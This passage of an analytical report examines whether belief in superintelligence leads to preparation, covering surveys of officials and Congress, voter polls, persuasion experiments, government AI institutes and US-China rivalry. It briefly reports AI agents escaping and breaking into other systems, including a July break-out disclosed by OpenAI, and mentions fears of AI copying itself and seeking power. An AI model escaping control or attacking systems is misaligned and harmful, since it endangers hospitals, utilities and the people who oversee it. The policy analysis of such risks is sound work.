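But across both years, more than half of them said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The 57% were partly right, since a township can do little about how OpenAI trains its models. But Hatz and colleagues note that Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape Washington state law. A county may also run the hospital or water system that an escaped AI agent breaks into.

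AI changes a lot in three years, so the local officials' answers may have changed again. But the two surveys do show that officials differ in how much their work involves AI. In IST's survey, 85% of respondents worked on AI risks and opportunities as part of their job, whereas most of the local officials had little reason to think about AI.

### What members of Congress have said

Members of Congress have to take positions on many issues, and many had said little about AI. An independent analyst spent a few hundred dollars to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, search the web for every current member's public statements about it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI and how much they worried about existential risk and focused on competition with China.

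The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The analyst concluded that roughly 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, about 4% of all members.

Some legislators stated their views clearly. Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, expected to see within our lifetime "new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own", and recalled what happened to the Neanderthals. He thinks superintelligence is possible, fairly near and dangerous. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, suggested that the finish line in the AI race might be human-level or greater machine cognition. He accepted that such a machine was possible but worried about who would build it first.

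Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore, because "one in a 1000 happens". A model that scores how seriously politicians take AGI may give him a high score, even though his argument would also work for someone who thought AGI very unlikely.

Other entries on the list are much less convincing. Eric Burlison, a Republican representative from Missouri, is listed for saying that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view that Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, could share. Dan Crenshaw, a Republican representative from Texas, is listed because he once recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky, which shows only that he was willing to listen. The analyst included a quotation or a note for each of the 21 members listed, but quoted only about five of them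 talking about machines that match or surpass people.

These problems come partly from using a language model as the judge. A score for "taking AGI seriously" combines whether a politician thinks AGI is possible, thinks it is near and thinks it matters, and the weighting is left to the model. The analyst checked the quotations, found very few errors, and thought a sample of the scores reasonable, but warned that the scores were noisy. Two people who know the subject could test how noisy by scoring fifty members without seeing the model's scores. If they agreed with each other much more often than with the model, the model's scores would be a poor basis for a count.

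The search could also miss a statement in a local radio interview or a newsletter, so the true number could be higher or lower than 20. A safer conclusion is that very few members had said publicly that machines might soon match or surpass people.

In this count, the members who took AGI seriously came from both parties. Most of those who worried most about existential risk were Democrats, while the most conservative members were more likely to focus on China. Polls of American voters showed a similar pattern.

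In April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics on AI and American power, where members soon raised much larger fears, the Associated Press reported. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the witnesses whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible rules, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

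Neither Crane nor Frost is on the analyst's list. They may have become worried after it was compiled. Anthropic's recent announcement of Mythos, a model the company considered too good at hacking for general release, troubled several members. Alternatively, the search may have missed something they said earlier. Their remarks also don't show what they believe about superintelligence. Crane asked a question, which need not reflect a belief, and Frost may have been thinking about unemployment.

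Burlison, who is on the list, praised the industry, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*, and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Other members asked about energy use, sexual images of real people, and chatbots that handle sensitive government data. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told the members he did not think AI would kill us, but said the government should seriously fund AI safety research.

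### Public statements and private belief

Silence is hard to interpret in a count like this, because members who have said nothing may still think AGI is near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 members of Congress privately think so, and that each has a 10% chance of having said so where a search would find it. The count would be about 20, but it would also be 20 if only 25 members thought so and 80% of them had said so. More than a third of Congress would already be convinced in the first case, and the obstacle would be that members do not speak up, whereas hardly anyone would be convinced in the second.

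Politicians have reasons to stay quiet about superintelligence. A member who warns about it may look foolish to voters worried about rent, or may upset a company about to build a data centre in the district. Politicians also have reasons to exaggerate. Frightening language gets a member into the news, and a senator who wants money for chip factories can find it useful to say that AGI is close whether or not he expects it. These pressures change with the political mood, so if warnings become popular, more members will make them, including some who have believed them for years.

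Official documents are an even weaker guide to what anyone privately believes. Several departments may negotiate a single sentence and settle on wording that none of them rejects. A later government may also change the wording because it wants a different policy, even if it agrees with its predecessor about what machines can do.

Actions that take effort are better evidence of belief than statements are. At 75, Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, which he probably wouldn't have done if he considered the subject science fiction. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative from Illinois, said he was working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act, which would take staff time away from other work. Even so, both men could be acting on a small probability, as Beyer said he was.

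A confidential survey removes the fear of looking foolish in public, but respondents may still have other reasons not to answer candidly. Sixteen of IST's respondents were interviewed and may have wanted to sound well informed to the interviewer. The difference between IST's results and the count in Congress cannot measure how much officials hide, because the two covered different people, asked different things and selected their subjects differently. Researchers could measure this directly by asking members of Congress IST's questions confidentially and comparing each member's answers with their public statements.

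Public statements are worth studying even when they are insincere. A legislator who wants to pass a bill needs to know what colleagues will defend in front of voters, because their private forecasts won't help the bill if they don't vote accordingly. Public statements also influence what other people believe. If 200 members privately expected AGI soon but only 20 had said so publicly, each of the 200 could look at the public record and conclude that almost nobody agreed with them.

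## Whether belief leads to preparation

More than a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct, but hardly any of them treat it as a leading political issue. Several governments have set up bodies to test advanced AI, even though voters put little pressure on them to do so. Researchers therefore have to test the link between belief and preparation separately for citizens and governments.

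### Fear that does not decide votes

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

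By those figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else, and the difference may be due to rounding. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made these voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority.

The headline's "don't care" is unfair to some of these voters. A voter who can name only two issues may choose the cost of living and a war, and still rank AI third. Others may think extinction is likely but doubt that any candidate could do much about it.

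Legislators have less reason to follow voters' views on an issue when it has low salience, meaning that few voters choose candidates because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of a state's voters would switch candidates over AI rules, 4% towards whoever supports the rules and 2% towards whoever opposes them. A senator who supports the rules gains a net two points. That could decide a close race, but a senator with a safe seat can ignore it, and one who expects an AI company to pay for advertisements against her may decide that supporting the rules would lose her more votes than it wins.

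Low public attention matters less for small measures. A minister can hire fifty testers even if few voters care about the subject. A law that lets officials stop a training run is much harder to pass, because AI companies will fight it and few voters will notice if legislators give in.

Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the danger affects people's own lives. He compares this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. The Argument's poll gives his view some support. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most present. Still, Roe is a poor guide to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would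 be left to vote. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

### Whether AI has become a bigger issue

The Argument's poll came before OpenAI disclosed its models' July break-out and before the public warnings of September. Later polls asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how registered voters rated 16 issues, one at a time, before the November congressional elections. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs* describes an AP-NORC poll about priorities for the next Congress, which reached 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October, according to Fakti.bg's *Americans want Congress to cut spending and end war*. The results look very different beside those of The Argument's poll and the AIMS survey of 2023:

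| Source | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world | 72% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | AI is very important to my vote | 44% |
| National Herald, October 2026 | New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | about 40% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% |

Most of the spread probably comes from the wording. Respondents can agree that AI safety is important without ranking it against other issues, but if they have to name their top two, choosing AI means leaving out healthcare or immigration. The 44% therefore does not show that AI has become more important to voters since June. AI ranked eleventh among Pew's 16 issues, while 84% of voters called the economy very important. 54% of Democratic voters said AI mattered to their vote, compared with 34% of Republican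 voters.

Questions that let people answer in their own words, or choose a single issue, are closer to The Argument's. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, from the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that when Pew asked voters what they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss, 29% named economic problems. Ethics in government came second with 9%, so at most 9% can have named AI. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important problem and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. That left at most about three in ten for all other issues combined. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' main priorities. AI may have become more salient over the year, but it was not one of the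 issues that dominated the election.

Asking the same people the same questions twice gives better evidence of change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of American adults surveyed in February and March and again in June and July. In total, 1,241 people answered both times. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, a change far too large to be chance. The second wave ended on 19 July, before the September warnings, so the survey doesn't measure their effect.

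People's fears for their own jobs have grown too. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. When 1,087 adults recorded themselves talking about AI for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), their most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation.

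Jain's point about people's own lives fits these results, since a nearby data centre is easier to picture than a superintelligence. Local opposition could slow AI development by making data centres harder to build, whatever residents think about superintelligence, but it would not give the government any more testers.

### What happens when researchers try to change beliefs

A poll cannot show that fear of AI causes support for regulation, because people who worry about AI may also favour regulation generally. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has this limitation. It examines how perceived risk and trust relate to support for slowing or banning AI among 1,099 Americans, but it does not vary the perceived risk. An experiment can vary perceived risk by randomly assigning what each participant reads.

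*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing this question. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts. Each text described experts predicting that "transformative AI" would replace workers in a wide range of professions. The texts differed only in the predicted date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then said when they expected their own and other people's jobs to be automated, how worried they were, and which policies they supported.

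Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job losses, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three texts and compared them with the control group, they found that reading about automation raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for the policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, possibly because readers found it more believable.

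These null results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), but it would often miss a smaller one.

The texts also did little to change when people expected job losses, according to UC Merced. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of messages than about the effect of beliefs. Suppose a text convinces one reader in ten that mass job losses are near, and one in five of those convinced then decides to support retraining. Support would rise by two percentage points, which this experiment would probably not detect, even though the belief had a considerable effect on the people who acquired it.

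Menon and Zhang also asked about jobs rather than superintelligence. A worker who expects to lose her job might reasonably save money, learn another trade or vote for a basic income. She would have fewer obvious ways to prepare for a superintelligence.

Support for a policy can also change without a change in how at risk people feel. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in the UK and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues think these participants were considering society as a whole instead of their own interests. If so, researchers who measure only personal worry could miss an important reason people support preparation.

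Helping people imagine a danger may influence them more than giving them a date for it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, in which some participants used generative AI to help write a personalized story that made a distant policy risk feel more immediate. In the experiment on science funding, their policy attitudes shifted by 0.16 standard deviations relative to those of people who read an ordinary scenario. The difference from a placebo exercise was 0.10 and could have been due to chance. In the experiment on protecting satellites from hackers, the differences were much larger, at 0.54 and 0.67.

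If attitudes follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.54 standard deviations would move a typical participant from the middle of the comparison group to about the 71st percentile. That is a substantial effect for one exercise, but nobody knows whether it would be as large for superintelligence, since the two topics gave such different results. A method that makes any danger feel close could also increase support for spending on a danger that is not real.

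Other experiments have changed what people believe about AI itself, but did not measure support for policy. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared descriptions that made AI sound human with descriptions that did not, and found little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could change views, the researchers also gave another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The reading had a substantial effect among the 97 people in this group whose answers they kept. The questions included whether people might be unable to turn off advanced AI systems. Everyone in the analysis had passed a reading test, and the session took 38 minutes on average, which is far more attention than most people give a warning about AI.

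A lecture can have an effect too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people at an event at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but this exaggerates the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. More of the audience also agreed afterward that the risk should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and the audience was not typical of the public, since its mean estimate was already about 50% before the event. By contrast, the AI experts in Field's survey barely changed their opinions after reading a short text.

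### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes people's belief that superintelligence is possible and then measures whether they support preparing for it. Such an experiment would have to change three beliefs separately. A random half of the participants would read the case that superintelligence is feasible, and the other half would read a neutral text. A second random draw would pick half of all participants to read that superintelligence may come soon, and a third would pick half to read that people could lose control of it. This makes eight groups, ranging from participants who read nothing about superintelligence to those who read all three arguments.

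Researchers would first check whether each text changed the belief it was meant to change. They could then offer participants a real choice, such as keeping a bonus payment or giving it to a group that tests AI systems. Alternatively, they could ask participants to divide a fixed public budget between AI testing and hospitals. Asking again after two months would show whether the effect lasted.

For each text, the study would need about 1,570 people who read it and as many who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Every participant helps to test all three texts, so about 3,140 people would be enough to measure the three separate effects. Testing how the beliefs work in combination would take many more. If the complacency view is right, the text on feasibility should increase support, though perhaps only among people who also read about loss of control.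 If that text changes what people believe but not what they would pay for, persuading doubters like Ruth's neighbour would probably do little for preparedness.

### What floods and earthquakes suggest

Researchers have long compared how much people fear natural hazards with what they do about them. In *The Risk Perception Paradox*, Wachinger, Renn and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies of floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides. They found that people's sense of risk depends most on personal experience of the hazard and trust in authorities and experts, and less on media coverage, age, education and income. The paradox is that people who see a high risk do not necessarily prepare for it, and sometimes do the opposite of what researchers expect.

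One explanation is that people leave preparation to authorities they trust. CARISMAND's *Trust in authorities becomes particularly important when it comes to risk preparedness* describes a Dutch study in which people who trusted their flood defences thought floods less likely and less severe, and were therefore less willing to protect themselves. A German study found the same pattern. Relying on the defences may be sensible if they are sound. Ruth, who trusts the off switch, has made a similar judgment about AI, and so has a voter who assumes somebody in government is dealing with it.

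Distrust can also keep people from preparing. Russo, writing on the disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, describes an evacuation exercise in June 2024 for residents of the Phlegraean Fields, a volcanic area near Naples. Seismic activity had increased, but few people took part, because many remembered how the authorities had forced people to move after an earthquake in 1980. The response to an AI emergency could also depend on public trust. If officials had to shut down a data centre that hospitals use, people who thought the emergency was invented might resist the order.

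A second explanation is that people see no useful action within their power, or lack the money and knowledge to take one. This seems especially relevant to superintelligence. A family can prepare for a flood by moving its valuables upstairs, but it can't do anything comparable about a runaway AI system. Most of what citizens can do is political, and one letter to a legislator is unlikely to change anything. Some voters in The Argument's poll may fear AI and still have no reason to put it first.

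The third explanation is that people may understand the danger and decide that living by the river is worth the risk. A town that depends on a data centre for tax revenue could make the same choice about AI, and so could a government that expects AI to bring economic growth.

Each explanation calls for a different response. Another frightening article will not help people who already feel powerless, but a specific task might. *The difficult path from perception to precautionary action* examines flood planning along the Danube and its tributaries in Germany, where local communities and citizens' groups helped to model new flood defences. It finds that taking part in planning can help people who see a risk to act on it.

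The paradox may also arise partly because researchers survey people only once. Suppose 50 of 100 homeowners fear a flood, and 30 of those 50 install barriers. Twenty of the 30 then feel safe and stop worrying. A researcher who surveys the town afterwards finds barriers at the homes of 10 of the 30 worried owners (33%) and 20 of the 70 who are not worried (29%). Fear seems almost unrelated to preparation, although every owner who installed a barrier did so out of fear. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring fear first and preparation later. The same problem would affect a comparison of governments, since officials with good testers and a rehearsed plan might be less alarmed than officials with neither.

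### What governments have built

A government has less reason to feel powerless than a household by a river, because it can pass laws and hire experts. But it can still leave preparation to someone else, such as an ally or the AI companies.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that belief did lead to action in 2023. It acknowledges that public concern does not necessarily change policy, but says that experts' warnings about superintelligence "triggered rapid political action". The warnings included the open letter calling for a six-month pause and, two months later, a one-sentence statement that treated extinction from AI as comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Britain then hosted the first global AI summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. By May 2024, a group of countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. If this account is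 right, a few people with access to ministers influenced policy more than widespread public concern had.

It is harder to tell whether belief led to preparation in Britain. The government wrote in 2021 that it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously, but it did not create a specialized testing body until two years later. In April 2023, after the open letter but before the statement on extinction, it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. The government wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's AI capabilities as well as work on safety. ChatGPT had been released only five months earlier and had impressed ministers. Fear of superintelligence may have been one motive, but commercial ambition and the arrival of ChatGPT would probably have led the government to act anyway.

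The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, and have published software that other testers can use. The institute relies on developers for access and cannot order them to withdraw a model, because it is not a regulator. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and placed more emphasis on crime and national security.

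Its American counterpart has a similar history. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. Britain's £100 million was much more, although it was meant to last longer than a year. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new tasks were to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, look for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. That September, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

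Both institutes continued testing after their governments removed "safety" from their names. Officials evidently thought it worth keeping testers who can tell whether a model helps hackers or weapon makers, and that judgment requires no belief in superintelligence. This supports the view that preparation, or at least testing, need not wait for agreement about superintelligence. But institutes that justify their work by present dangers may neglect loss of control.

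The AI Futures Steering Committee is a better test, because the law that created it mentions AGI. The American defence law for fiscal year 2026 required the Defence Department to set up the committee by April 2026 to study where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI, and to propose how the department should adopt and control such systems. Somebody in Congress therefore thought AGI plausible enough to plan for. Most members may not have, since the enormous bill also paid the armed forces, and a few convinced legislators or staff can add a committee to such a bill without persuading anyone else. The committee's report is due by the end of January 2027, so it is too early to judge what the committee has achieved, and the report would make the country better prepared only if it led to staff, money and procedures.

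Belief should matter most in emergency planning for loss of control, because people who think it impossible have little reason to plan for it. In 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, published proposals for detecting such an incident, alerting people with authority, and containing the system. These are recommendations to governments and don't show that any government can carry them out. Most of the national security practitioners in the previous section expected superintelligence, but several doubted that any institution had a working procedure for responding to a loss of control.

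In these four cases, governments developed the most capacity where officials also had another reason to want it. Testing helps against criminals and foreign rivals, and governments have paid for it. Plans for responding to an AI system that nobody can stop have fewer other uses, and most of the public work on them comes from outside government. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and some plans may be secret. Institutes may also be quicker to create than procedures that involve several ministries, private companies and other countries.

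## Whether rivalry turns belief into racing

A government that thinks superintelligence is feasible has a reason to race only if it also thinks a rival is trying to build it and might finish first. It can be wrong about the rival even if superintelligence is feasible. American leaders misjudged rivals in this way twice within about twenty years, over the atomic bomb and then over long-range missiles.

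### Rivals who were further behind than they seemed

Most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb, including Einstein, Fermi and Leo Szilard, feared that Germany would build one first. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Germany was not making a comparable effort. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Albert Speer, who ran arms production, and the physicists on the German project expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

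Both governments thought a bomb was possible. Their timelines were also similar, since the Americans, with far more money, took about three years from 1942. Germany held back because it expected the war to end before a bomb was ready, while the Americans went ahead because they feared Germany. No one could have predicted which of them would race just from knowing that both thought a bomb was feasible.

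Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942. Even a 10% chance that Hitler alone would have atomic weapons could justify a project that cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. They fault the poor intelligence. If the Americans had known how little Germany was doing, they could have spent the money elsewhere in the war and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. Soviet spies would also have had no American designs to steal.

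However, better intelligence might not have stopped the work. In late 1944, Allied investigators read the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left around that time because the German threat had gone, but he was a rare exception. By then the United States had already spent most of the money and was still at war with Japan, so it had reasons to continue without a German threat.

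The "missile gap" was a plainer error. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. A 1961 American intelligence estimate, later described by the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, put the Soviet total at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined them and kept the true figures secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American rush to build missiles hastened a situation in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

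They chose these cases because the racers were wrong, and they acknowledge that not every sprint is a mistake. Two examples are too few to establish how often a feared rival turns out to be far behind. The cases do show that able people with access to secret information can misjudge a rival by a factor of ten or more, even when the technology works.

AI may be harder to judge than missiles, because a satellite can photograph a launch site but not the abilities of software. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that others may then spend heavily trying to copy abilities that nobody has. In 2022 they thought American warnings of an "AI gap" with China were overblown, since the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. One reader of their article replied that sabotaging Germany's supply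 of heavy water in Norway gave the Allies an alternative to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects in much the same way.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. MeriTalk reports that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year was for Congress to fund a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

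The commission evidently believed that somebody could build such a system. On the complacency view, we would expect people with that belief to ask for testers and emergency plans, but the commission's top request was to be the first to build the system.

The report's evidence about China mostly showed competition in general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's claim that the US and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, cites the report's claim that China was catching up in AI. Jacob Helberg, a commission member who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power.

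None of these claims shows that China was trying to build AGI, since a country can catch up in AI by making better translation software and factory robots. Helberg's point is a reason for anyone to want to be first, whatever China is doing. One critic called the evidence for a militarized race "threadbare". Better evidence would be a state budget for enormous training runs, an order to Chinese laboratories to pool their chips, or an official plan that names AGI as its goal. A secret programme might leave no such traces, as the Americans knew from their own example, so the lack of them would not prove that China wasn't trying to build AGI.

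The commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore apt, though presumably not in the way it intended. Like the hypothetical minister's speech in an earlier section, the comparison could also have prompted the rival to start a larger programme as a precaution. Congress later required a committee on AGI, which was a far smaller step than a new Manhattan Project.

More recent estimates of where the United States and China stand depend on what is measured. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. He argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research, because a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If he is right, the United States could slow down without losing much. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports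 that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, which could greatly narrow the American lead. If five American companies shared the American total equally and China put all of its computing power into one project, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. That lead would be too small to reassure a nervous official.

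### What Chinese officials and companies say

Chinese officials talk about AI mainly as something to develop, spread and govern. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote "the development and governance of AI", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that in September he said China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

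China's main recent plan, "AI Plus", has a similar emphasis. The State Council issued it in August 2025 to put AI into industry, research, consumer goods and public services. It aims for over 70% of people to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. Measuring success by adoption is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change the world through slow adoption than to a race for superintelligence.

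But Chinese officials have not dismissed the more extreme possibilities. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that listed the risk that future AI systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Somebody who thinks superintelligence is impossible could say the same about drones, so the remark is weak evidence of what Xi believes.

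Some Chinese companies have stated much bolder aims. DeepSeek has described AGI as its goal since it began. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said at his company's annual conference that AGI was certain to come and was only a step towards artificial superintelligence. These companies have ambitions like those of American developers, and the same reasons to impress investors and recruits.

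China has companies that say they want to build superintelligence, but its government publicly asks mostly for useful products and human control. This doesn't prove restraint, because the state could back the companies' larger ambitions at any time, and its officials have no more reason than American ones to announce what they privately expect. Still, the fact that Chinese companies are good at AI is not enough to show that China's government is racing to AGI.

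### One dialogue with two names

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, both governments announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had agreed in May to begin such a dialogue, and they scheduled its next exchange for November. They described the arrangement differently:

| | American description | Chinese description |
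|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Subjects officials have raised | Uncontrollable agents, weapons capabilities reaching non-state actors, testing before release | AI development and governance, security risks, human control |
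| Worldwide rules | Trump opposes global regulation of AI | The United Nations should have the central role |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it attached importance to the American position. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so holding a dialogue under that name does not mean either government has accepted Bostrom's idea.

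The incident channel matters more than the name because it could become the warning line between governments that preparedness requires. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology publication InfoCom, notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

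Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. He said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that officials would have warnings to pass on. The two governments would then need an agreed threshold and technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the channel to cover events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

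As of 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described much of this as a plan. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting eight days later, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden that humans would keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

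The race continued through the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used it to oppose global AI regulation. Days before the summit, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

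The chip restrictions and the dialogue are compatible. A government can want to win a competition and also want a way to reach its rival if one of its own systems goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. But the chip restrictions cost both countries money, while the dialogue has so far cost them very little, so the restrictions are better evidence of each government's priorities.

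### What developers gain from claims of power and danger

A company that publicizes what its AI can do attracts customers and researchers as well as the investors Salvaggio described. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

A developer also has reasons to play down danger, and these became stronger in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that the model had similar capabilities. A developer that announces a dangerous ability may therefore lead the government to hold back its product.

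If a company says its model is too good at hacking for general release, it also advertises the model's skill with computers. It gains much less by admitting that its own agents escaped and attacked another company, since buyers also want a product that does what they ask. Outsiders should therefore find that admission more convincing than the claim about hacking, because a developer's interest in boasting doesn't explain it.

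### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that developers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause.

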